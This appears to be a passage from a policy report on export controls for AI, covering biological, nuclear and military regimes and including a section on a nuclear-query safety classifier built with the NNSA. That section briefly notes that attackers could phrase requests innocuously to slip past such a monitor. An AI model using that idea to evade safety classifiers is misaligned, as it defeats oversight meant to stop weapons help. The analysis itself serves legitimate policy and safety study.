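Scientists' main objection to all these measures is that they could delay treatments. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, shows what open tools can achieve. Its developers and their partners have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, as King notes. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, expects design tools to speed up drug discovery and vaccine development by giving researchers insights that once took years of experiments.

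Predictions of how a virus might escape immunity, for example, are hard to control because an attacker could use them to choose a mutation, while a vaccine maker needs them to prepare for the next variant. Leaving human viruses out of a model's training data makes the model less useful to both. A licence allows an official to distinguish between them, but the official must decide while the outbreak is still under way.

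BIS met an early version of this objection in 2021, when a respondent warned that controls on synthesizer software could damage research with allies. The respondent pointed out that making vaccines and drugs involves many of the same materials and equipment as making weapons. BIS answered that exports to Australia Group members generally wouldn't need a licence. That answers the concern for a laboratory in Germany or Japan, but not for one in Brazil, Indonesia or most of Africa, where researchers may have the greatest need for tools to study local diseases.

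Supporters of narrower controls can reply more convincingly that these controls would affect very little research. The proposed data levels would leave most data open, and restrictions on Red tools would have covered 13 of the 57 tools that RAND Europe and its partner examined. Verified scientists could still use restricted tools and data. But the burden would fall unevenly, because a famous university can prove its legitimacy much more easily than a new company or a small hospital. A fair system would need quick decisions, a right of appeal, and some way for researchers without well-known employers to qualify.

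Some of the risk may be easier to reduce in the laboratory than in the software. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate attacks and should pay more attention to accidents. According to the paper, AI will probably increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it, including poorly funded laboratories and hobbyists with no harmful intentions. Most of that work should benefit medicine and public health. Better safety systems would allow it to grow and make dangerous materials harder to steal.

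*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) similarly considers DNA screening and laboratory regulation alongside the governance of data and AI tools. Screening is particularly useful for open models because a DNA manufacturer can refuse a dangerous order regardless of which model designed the sequence or where the customer downloaded the model. It doesn't stop someone who owns a synthesizer, so the older controls on those machines and their software still matter.

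## Nuclear technology rules applied to AI

A government that wants separate licensing for nuclear AI can start from existing rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls on atomic information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The 1954 act that replaced it still governs the field. It requires permission for American help to foreign nuclear programmes and keeps weapon designs secret.

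The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Nexus* describes how three agencies divide responsibility for nuclear export controls. The Energy Department controls assistance to foreign programmes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls nuclear equipment and materials, and BIS controls dual-use items. AI matters most to the Energy Department because that agency is responsible for controlling knowledge.

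### Part 810

The Department of Energy's main rule, 10 CFR Part 810, covers anyone under US jurisdiction who directly or indirectly takes part in developing or producing special nuclear material abroad. Ordinary power reactors produce plutonium, a special nuclear material, so the rule applies to civil power stations as well as enrichment plants.

Part 810 controls "technology", which includes both technical data and assistance. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, technical data includes models, algorithms and computer codes if they could influence, even indirectly, how someone makes special nuclear material. Assistance includes instruction, training, consulting, working knowledge and anything else the Energy Secretary adds. An American engineer who uses unpublished know-how to talk a foreign operator through a reactor problem is giving assistance, even without sharing a document.

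The Secretary has authorised some of this help in advance. Under eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*, companies can help facilities in countries listed in an appendix without applying for permission. The Secretary approved adding the Philippines and Singapore in September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*. PolicyRisk's *U.S. Quietly Clears Nuclear Tech Exports to Thailand* reports that Thailand followed on 16 June 2026.

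For other countries, a company needs a specific authorisation. The State Department has to agree, and officials consider factors such as whether the country accepts international safeguards and could get similar help elsewhere. Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and plutonium fuel need a specific authorisation for every foreign country, including allies. No authorisation covers work that a company has reason to know is meant to help design or build a nuclear explosive.

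### Whether an AI model can fall under it

Part 810 exempts publicly available information, technology that someone has published or prepared for publication, and the results of fundamental research. A plain reading of the text gives these results for three AI products, depending on the buyer:

| AI product | Recipient | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot explaining textbook reactor physics | Anyone | Exempt |
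| Reactor simulator trained on a company's private data | Power company in Thailand | General authorisation |
| The same simulator | Power company in a country outside the appendix | Specific authorisation |
| Unpublished model for tuning enrichment centrifuges | Any foreign country | Specific authorisation |
| Any of these, unless exempt, when the seller has reason to know it is for a bomb | Any foreign recipient | No authorisation available |

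The simulator is a fairly easy case because the regulation names algorithms and computer codes. Whether Part 810 applies to an AI product also depends on which part of the plant the product deals with. The rule covers the reactor core, the equipment that controls its power, and the main components of its primary coolant system. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) cites research on using machine learning to predict faults in a plant's circulating water system, which carries away waste heat. A program for that system's pumps probably falls outside the rule, while a similar one for the primary coolant pumps would fall inside.

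A company can use a faster route for software that makes an existing reactor safer to run, even in a country outside the appendix. The country must have a safeguards agreement, and the Energy Department must approve the work in writing within 45 days of notice.

A new answer that a chatbot generates is harder to classify. Suppose a model combines a hundred public papers into a new design for a fuel assembly. The papers are exempt, but nobody has published the design. The developer could argue that a design anyone can get by asking a free chatbot is generally accessible to the public. That argument would be weaker for a model sold only to a few nuclear companies.

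The argument that customers never receive the weights is important under the EAR, but the developer couldn't rely on it under Part 810. Instruction and consulting count as assistance there even if no file is transferred. It's unclear, though, whether an automatic answer counts as the company's instruction if no employee knows about it. Section 744.2 of the EAR depends on what the exporter knows about the end use, whereas Part 810's basic authorisation requirement doesn't mention knowledge. Read literally, that requirement could make a chatbot provider liable for a single unpublished answer about reactor design.

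The Energy Department doesn't appear to have published guidance on how Part 810 applies to AI models. Companies can ask its nonproliferation office, which normally replies within 30 days, but in most cases only a written interpretation from the department's General Counsel is binding. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) requires consultation with department lawyers when a model needs training on data with protective markings, but this internal precaution doesn't help an exporter decide whether a model needs authorisation. The Secretary could settle much of the question without new legislation by using the power to define other forms of assistance.

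### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's software controls

Other supplier countries control nuclear knowledge through the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists, one for items made especially for nuclear use and one for dual-use goods. Members also control the technology required to develop, produce or use a listed item, whether provided as documents or training. They exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

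The dual-use list includes some software, mostly tied to particular machines. One entry covers software specially designed to make an unlisted frequency changer perform as well as a listed one. Enrichment plants use frequency changers to control the speed of centrifuge motors. An AI controller built to improve an unlisted frequency changer in this way would fit the entry. A general chatbot that could write the same code probably wouldn't, because its developer didn't design it specially for that task.

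The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls it critical for the group to keep its guidelines up to date as technology advances. Updating them to cover AI may be difficult, since the members decide by consensus and couldn't agree on 3D printing in 2016.

### Information that is secret from its creation

Part 810 authorisations cover only unclassified information. The Atomic Energy Act puts more sensitive knowledge in a category called Restricted Data. It includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it.

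Unlike most government secrets, which become secret when an official classifies them, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student working from library books. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson consider what the doctrine means for a model that uses public sources to work out how to build a nuclear weapon.

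Their main precedent is a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland wrote it for the magazine *The Progressive* using public sources and interviews. The government admitted that the science was public but objected to the "exposition of certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

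Language models are also good at combining scattered facts. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would find a model liable for communicating Restricted Data if it explained how to build a bomb, even from public sources. That seems too confident, because the case produced only a preliminary order from one judge, and the criminal penalties they describe require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A developer that didn't know what its model had written would have a reasonable defence.

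However, the defence is weaker if the developer has publicly warned that its models might help build nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the government could use such warnings as evidence that the developer had reason to expect harm. Developers would then have a legal incentive to say less about the danger, even though a safety regulator would want them to say more.

A company that tests its model by getting it to produce a nuclear weapon design may also have created Restricted Data on its own computers. It may be unable to tell whether the design would work, because the information needed to check it is classified.

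Zhang and Henderson distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. If a developer can stop a hosted model from revealing a design, perhaps only the model's answers can become Restricted Data. If users can retrieve the design from published weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the developer couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Zhang and Henderson ask the government to set thresholds and tell developers how to test for them.

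The doctrine is broader than an export control because it applies even when one American gives the information to another. Zhang and Henderson argue that it might therefore override state laws on nuclear information from AI. They also question whether restricting information is the right approach, because Morland did not need a language model to work out the design of a hydrogen bomb.

Case Lackner and Kara (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that a terrorist group might be able to build a crude bomb using information that is already public. The main obstacle is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments keep under guard.

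In 2025 workshops, these experts told AI developers they were more concerned about theft and sabotage. A model could combine planning documents, satellite pictures and court records to find a poorly protected plant, or fill in text that officials had blacked out. Part 810 would do little about this, because much of the material is public and knowing where guards are posted doesn't help anyone operate a reactor. The experts were also unsure how much the newest models add, since older software can search large amounts of data too.

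### The nuclear query classifier

Anthropic dealt with the secrecy problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency began testing the company's Claude models in a top-secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

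After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which works rather like a spam filter. The company couldn't give the agency its users' conversations, so it wrote artificial ones, and NNSA staff checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

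In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it labelled the other 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, a far higher share than in real use. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company used more than 300 artificial prompts. If the percentages come from that set, only about 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have roughly a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80.

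If a classifier with a 1% error rate screened 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten of the dangerous conversations.

Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing events. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations in groups identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately alarming, whereas a careful attacker would try to sound like an engineering student.

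Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers the project security theatre. Khlaaf argues that the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to any claim that the classifier keeps secrets from leaking, but it is less persuasive if a model can assemble something new from public facts. The classifier could also identify a user who is trying to build a weapon, even if the model's answers are useless.

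Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. In January 2026 the Forum listed classifiers as one possible safeguard but didn't name any other company that had adopted Anthropic's. It reported that secrecy still makes it hard for developers to design tests and decide what level of risk is too high.

The partnership soon became uncertain. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson then told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has sections on chemical and biological tests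 but none devoted to nuclear weapons. The company may still be running the classifier, but outsiders can't tell from the card how well it now works.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law signed the next month declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

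Both texts cover how a government uses AI, whether its armed forces bought the software abroad, wrote it themselves or downloaded it. An export licence applies at the point of sale and can't regulate use in the same way. A licensing officer could approve early-warning software for an allied country, but that country's commanders would still have to decide how far to trust a warning.

The two texts also leave room for AI to influence the decision. If a program reported that missiles were on their way and the president had six minutes to respond, a person would still make the choice, but it might depend almost entirely on the program being right. The joint statement also has no inspection system, so neither government can check what the other's officers see on their screens.

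A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned a related question that neither text settles. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official said the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The two sides gave very different accounts of the discussion. Shooting down a missile is a different decision from launching one, though it may leave people just as little time to think.

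Salem reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology to fire nuclear or conventional weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. A supplier can restrict use by contract only if the customer accepts the terms. Shortly after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included human responsibility for the use of force.

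## Military AI between munitions lists and dual-use lists

Arms export law already controls some military AI, usually because it is part of a weapon or was written for one. Governments put items designed for military use on a munitions list, separate from the dual-use list. In the United States, the State Department licenses munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) instead of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

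Suppose a company sells a program that finds vehicles in aerial photos. A version that counts cars for city planners is probably EAR99, and the company can sell it to most countries without a licence. If the company builds the same neural network into a missile's guidance system, the network becomes part of a munition, and nearly every foreign sale needs State Department approval. A foreign manufacturer that installs an American munitions component generally needs American permission to resell the finished product, however small the component is. The EAR often waive that requirement when the American share of a product is small.

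### How the ITAR reach AI

The ITAR cover information and assistance as well as hardware. The definition in eCFR's *Technical data* includes information required to design, develop, operate or repair a defence article, the ITAR's name for a listed item. The copy of the rules on CustomsMobile adds software "directly related to defense articles". Flight software written for a military drone would therefore count, and the weights of a network trained to steer it probably would too. Labelled radar images might also count if a developer needed them to build a listed target-recognition system.

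Under eCFR's *Defense service*, an American also needs permission to help foreigners design, modify or use a defence article, even if the work is done in the United States. An engineer who tunes a foreign army's own targeting model for its missiles may be providing a defence service without exporting any software. Giving foreign forces military training is also a defence service, and the definition of training includes "military advice". It's unclear whether a chatbot that tutors a foreign brigade in infantry tactics would qualify, because the drafters had human instructors in mind.

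Several entries on the US Munitions List describe functions that a machine performs on its own. The table shows the entries closest to AI, as they appeared in the eCFR in July 2026.

| Entry | What the system does | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VIII(h)(12) | Lets drones coordinate with each other without human input | None on size or customer |
| VIII(h)(8) | Changes an aircraft's path to reduce the risk from hostile threats, without the pilot's input | None on size or customer |
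| XI(a)(3)(xxii) | Radar that recognises targets by their structure, such as a tank rather than a car | Resolution better than 0.3 m |
| XI(a)(8) | Unattended ground sensors that detect, track or classify targets | Must also form their own network and locate themselves |
| XII(c)(6)(iii) | Multispectral imaging that automatically identifies military or intelligence targets | Must be an infrared imaging system |
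| XX(a)(10) | Uncrewed submersibles designed to run without human interaction for over 24 hours or 70 nautical miles | Over 3,000 pounds |

None of these entries mentions neural networks or training operations, so they cover both hand-written and learned algorithms, which has helped them stay applicable as techniques changed. But some also cover civilian products. A large unarmed robot that maps the seabed for a week at a time fits the submersible entry, because the drafters treated endurance without human contact as a sign of military value.

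The threat-adaptive entry is better targeted. An autopilot that steers around a thunderstorm falls outside it because a storm isn't a hostile threat. The State Department clarified this entry's wording in *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, which suggests that exporters had found the earlier text hard to apply.

Autonomy makes little difference to whether a ground vehicle counts as a munition. In a January 2025 revision of the list, the State Department confirmed that how such a vehicle is controlled and how it moves are irrelevant (Federal Register, 2025). A four-legged robot is therefore judged by the same criteria as a truck, and it is probably listed if it carries a weapon, whether or not a soldier steers it.

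### The swarming entry

The first entry in the table is the closest current American law comes to a permanent application control on military AI. It covers flight control and vehicle management systems for drones with "swarming capability". To be covered, the drones must operate without human input and interact with each other to avoid collisions and fly in formation. They must also be able to adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, to coordinate targeting.

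A drone light show is probably outside the swarming entry, because a computer on the ground usually works out every path in advance and the drones do not adapt to one another. A team of firefighting drones is harder to classify. If the drones divide a forest among themselves and reroute when smoke blocks the view, they are adapting to their operational environment, a phrase the entry does not limit to combat. Unlike the neighbouring entry on flight controls that adapt to damage, the swarming entry is not limited to systems specially designed for listed aircraft. A careful seller of firefighting drones would ask the State Department for a ruling.

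A positive ruling could affect aircraft as well as software, because the list separately covers drones specially designed to incorporate a defence article. If a company designs an ordinary drone around a swarming controller, the whole aircraft may count as a munition. The State Department leaves licensing of some other flight components to the Commerce Department once a manufacturer installs them in a less sensitive military aircraft, but it makes no such exception for swarming.

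Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has relaxed its controls on the drones themselves. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* made it easier to export commercial drones with a maximum flight time of under an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, on the ground that many foreign companies make them. An American company can now more easily sell a hundred small drones to an ally, but may need a munitions licence for the program that makes them work together. This division is sensible if coordination is what makes cheap drones a serious weapon, but it works less well if the buyer can write that program or get it from a supplier outside the United States.

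### The first list entry for a single AI application

The January 2020 control on software for analysing geospatial imagery is an example of a dual-use entry written for one AI application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a licence to export the software anywhere except Canada.

The entry, ECCN 0D521, covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network well suited to pictures, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of measured points that describe a surface). The software also had to do all four of the following:

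- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples
- adjust the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on the examples
- use the trained network to find matching objects in new imagery

An analyst could use such a program to mark a few dozen missile launchers in satellite pictures and then search a whole province for more. The entry covered only complete tools that let a non-programmer do this. It did not cover software without a graphical interface, and it apparently did not cover a finished launcher detector, since that product would no longer train anything. The second omission is odd, because an army that needed results quickly might prefer the finished detector.

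The legal route BIS took helps explain why its rule was so narrow. Many companies expected the first AI control to come from the review of emerging technologies that Congress ordered in 2018, which covered AI in very general terms. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the January rule was not such a control. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) also found no direct connection between the rule and the review. BIS instead used its temporary 0Y521 series, which dates from 2012 according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020). The rule's detailed list of features reads like a description of one kind of product that had worried officials, and it did not affect the rest of the AI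 industry.

Seidel reports that in January 2021 BIS extended the control for a second year, to 6 January 2022. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) quotes the original reason for the control, that the software might give the United States "a significant military or intelligence advantage". The EAR normally allow such an extension only if the government has proposed the control to other supplier states. Wassenaar does not seem to have added a matching entry, and the American control appears to have ended without a permanent replacement.

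This first test had mixed results. The four features gave exporters something definite to check, which a phrase like "AI for military use" would not have done. However, BIS defined the software more by its technique than by the danger it posed. Researchers began using transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, for image recognition later in 2020, and a program built on them could do the same job without a convolutional network. The control was also unilateral, so a foreign company using no American inputs could keep selling similar software. Drafters of a future entry could fix the first problem by naming the function, as the swarming entry does, but they would need other countries to agree to fix the second.

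### Autonomy in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the missile regime

Wassenaar's munitions list includes software specially designed for military use in command and intelligence systems, for simulating military operations, and, since 2019, for offensive military cyber operations. An AI program written for an army's command post could fall under these entries, but a commercial program the army buys off the shelf would not, because it was not designed for military use.

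The dual-use list classifies civil drones mainly by endurance. It covers those that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and those that can fly for at least 30 minutes and cope with strong gusts. Autonomy is not a criterion, so a hobby drone with a 25-minute battery would fall outside the entry even if it had an excellent target-recognition model.

The Missile Technology Control Regime controls drones mainly by range and payload, and its strictest rules cover those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. One entry covers drones fitted to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, which could spread a chemical or biological agent, if they can either navigate autonomously or fly under remote control beyond the operator's sight. Because remote control is enough, autonomy makes little difference to whether this entry applies. A small attack drone that chooses its own targets over a range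 of 40 km falls outside the regime, although it may be on a national munitions list.

Members could add entries that describe autonomy directly, but both groups decide by consensus and Russia belongs to both. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members have struggled to agree with it on controls for new technology that they are trying to keep from it. Proposing an AI entry would also reveal to Russian officials which capabilities the proposers fear and at what level of performance.

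Some members have responded by adopting the same entries separately. In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, with an exception for countries that had introduced equivalent rules. The EU's September 2025 update to its dual-use list also included items that members of the supplier groups had been unable to adopt together. Separate adoption is probably the most realistic route for a military AI entry, but it leaves out countries that copy the Wassenaar list and don't follow agreements made outside it.

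Consensus can also prevent members from loosening old rules. After failing to persuade the missile regime to relax its treatment of slower drones, the United States announced in July 2020 that it would treat drones flying below 800 km/h as less sensitive anyway. Russia can't fully explain the lack of AI entries, because members had trouble agreeing on intrusion software and 3D printing well before 2022.

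### Rules on use and rules on transfer

Most international proposals on military AI concern how armed forces may use it rather than who may acquire it, which is what export rules control. Diplomats have nonetheless looked to three processes for shared rules that might affect transfers.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is the only one of the three that is mainly about transfers. Its parties may not export arms if they know the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases they must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and refuse the export if an overriding risk remains. The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks to small arms, plus ammunition and parts. An armed autonomous drone could count as a combat aircraft. It is doubtful that the treaty covers a targeting program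 sold by itself, because the clause on parts applies to exports in a form that provides the capability to assemble the weapons, and software doesn't fit that wording easily.

Parties could interpret the treaty broadly in their national laws, or amend it. Unlike Wassenaar members, they can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote if they can't reach consensus. But an amendment would bind only the parties that accepted it. Russia has not joined the treaty. The United States signed it but announced in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify it. China joined in 2020.

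The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are broader and voluntary. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. The *Blueprint* calls for keeping humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons and for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The second aim is close to that of export controls, but the document does not require licences. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

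The summits also produced an expert commission, whose September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, is mainly about building responsibility into a system throughout its development and use. At present, a company can satisfy every export rule with a product that works badly. Exporting governments could apply the report's approach by having licensing officers ask whether the seller has tested a targeting system in conditions like the buyer's, or whether the buyer's soldiers have had training on its errors.

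### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The third process is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. For more than ten years, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

In October 2026, real negotiations seemed possible. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The same article reports that 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution on 29 October.

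The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. The pro-treaty majority gave up a "framework protocol", then a protocol, and then an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

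Under the final mandate, a group of government experts is to develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) lists Israel as another opponent of binding rules and puts the number of supporters at around 100. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

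For export control, the absence of the word "prohibitions" may matter as much as the absence of "negotiate". The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers bans the transfer of those weapons as well as their use. A protocol on autonomous weapons could have done the same, giving licensing officials a shared rule to apply. They can still get one if the experts produce a binding text with a transfer clause, but any member now has two chances to block it, one over its content and another over its legal form.

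Some observers want to continue negotiations outside the CCW. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated this way, and both ban transfers, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict exports by its members and might stigmatize the weapons, but it wouldn't bind the largest exporters.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could miss much military AI. For example, a program might rank 200 possible targets for an officer who approves each one after a few seconds' thought. The program isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition because it doesn't engage the targets itself. An export rule could still cover it, because a licensing officer can decide that a particular army shouldn't have it without settling how much human control is enough.

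### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. The EU's legislators reasoned that national security remains the responsibility of member states, and that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

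The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to the police, the police version must comply with the Act. If an army lends its system to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to that use. The Act also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a chatbot to the public still has those duties if it also sells to a defence ministry.

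The exclusion does limited damage to export control because the Act is mainly about systems sold or used inside the EU. A French company that built a targeting system solely for an army in Asia would largely fall outside the Act even without the exclusion. French officials would assess the sale under national arms export law and the EU's common criteria for arms exports, which include the buyer's respect for humanitarian law and the risk that it will pass the arms on. If the system weren't on the military list, the dual-use regulation might still apply.

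The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk civilian systems to document their testing and accuracy, but it excludes military systems. Similar documents would help an officer decide whether to license a military system, but the officer has to ask for them or rely on the seller's description.

### When an army adapts a general-purpose model

Entries that define items by function or design are poorly suited to a language model that an army uses to summarise reports and draft plans, because the model has no single function to list and its developer trained it for general use. For example, some entries in the munitions list's category on imaging and guidance cover items specially designed for a military end user. An explanatory note excludes an item from these entries if company records from the time of development show that its developer knew both military and non-military customers would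 use it, or had no particular user in mind.

The note makes sense for a thermal camera that both firefighters and soldiers buy. If drafters applied the same test to AI, nearly every general model would be exempt, even one whose biggest customer was an army. To qualify, the developer would only need ordinary business plans from before training began.

Adapting a commercial model can change whether it needs a munitions licence. Suppose a contractor trains one copy to transcribe and analyse intercepted radio traffic for a foreign intelligence service. That copy probably needs a licence, because the munitions list covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyses the electromagnetic spectrum. If the contractor trains another copy to summarise captured paper documents for the same service, that entry doesn't apply, because paper isn't part of the spectrum. The second copy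 serves the same purpose and may be just as valuable. The EAR's end-use rule on military intelligence would probably cover it, but the EAR's rule on ordinary military customers doesn't cover EAR99 software going to China.

The State Department can close such a gap for a particular product under Category XXI of the munitions list, which lets it add any unlisted article until it has written a proper entry. It could use this power for an adapted model much as BIS uses its temporary series, but it would first have to learn that the model existed. China's draft ban on exporting certain AI agents avoids some of the difficulty by defining them by their intended work, but it leaves exporters unsure what counts as defence work.

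Controlling the help a supplier gives may be more practical than classifying the model. A contractor that fine-tunes a model for a foreign brigade and connects it to the brigade's artillery knows who the customer is and what the work is for. The rules on defence services suit that situation quite well, whatever the model was originally designed to do.

Export controls do much less when an army adapts an openly available model itself. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the researchers didn't need Meta's help, and Meta had no export request that it could refuse.

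## Where the regimes overlap, conflict and leave gaps

An American company that sells an AI system abroad may have to deal with the State Department, the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, BIS and the Treasury's sanctions office. Each has its own rules and its own definition of what it controls. BIS's *Part 734* says exporters may sometimes have to comply with more than one programme for the same item.

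### The order of classification

A lawyer checks the munitions list first, because a match there usually determines which agency is in charge. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review*, if the munitions list describes an item, even in a catch-all paragraph, the lawyer doesn't need to check the dual-use list.

Under the State Department's *22 CFR Part 120*, the intended use of a product after export is not, by itself, a factor in whether the arms rules apply. The rules cover a listed targeting program even if a charity buys it, but they don't cover an ordinary chatbot just because an army does. The department can, however, designate an unlisted product that performs as well as a listed one.

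The next step is to check the nuclear rules. The arms rules do not apply to some items, including certain naval reactor technology, to the extent that the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls them. For most civilian AI, this means checking whether Part 810 treats the product as help for a foreign nuclear programme.

If neither set of rules covers the system, the lawyer turns to the Commerce Control List and begins with the "600 series", which contains military items that BIS took over from the State Department. These entries take priority over the rest of the list. Within the series, the lawyer checks entries that name the item before catch-alls for unnamed parts. The last step is to check the end use and end user, which still applies if the item turns out to be EAR99.

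A company unsure whether the arms rules apply can ask the State Department for a ruling. Officials consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and give a preliminary response within ten working days. If there is no final answer after 45 days, the company may ask them to speed up, but that could be a long wait for a developer that changes its model every week.

It is risky for exporters to ask BIS, rather than the State Department, which agency controls a product. BIS will classify the product, but exporters may not rely on its classification as proof that BIS has jurisdiction. A start-up could therefore hold a BIS letter classifying its drone software as EAR99 and later learn from the State Department that the software is a munition.

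### "Specially designed" and "required"

Many list entries cover only software "specially designed" for some purpose. The State Department and BIS define the phrase almost identically, in two stages that lawyers call "catch and release."

The definition covers software if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry. It also covers any software for use in or with a listed item, which could include a simple program that schedules repairs for a military aircraft.

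The release stage then lets some of that software out. The State Department recognises five grounds for release and BIS six. Three of them matter most for AI:

- the developer knew that the software was for both listed and unlisted products
- the developer made it for general use, with no particular product in mind
- it does the same job, equally well, as software already in use with an unlisted product

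A company can rely on either of the first two grounds only if it has records from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts, even if the civilian market looks obvious afterwards.

BIS illustrates the catch stage with a garage door opener. The opener's signal could set off an explosive, but the opener is not specially designed for detonation because it lacks the range and advanced encoding that detonation equipment usually needs.

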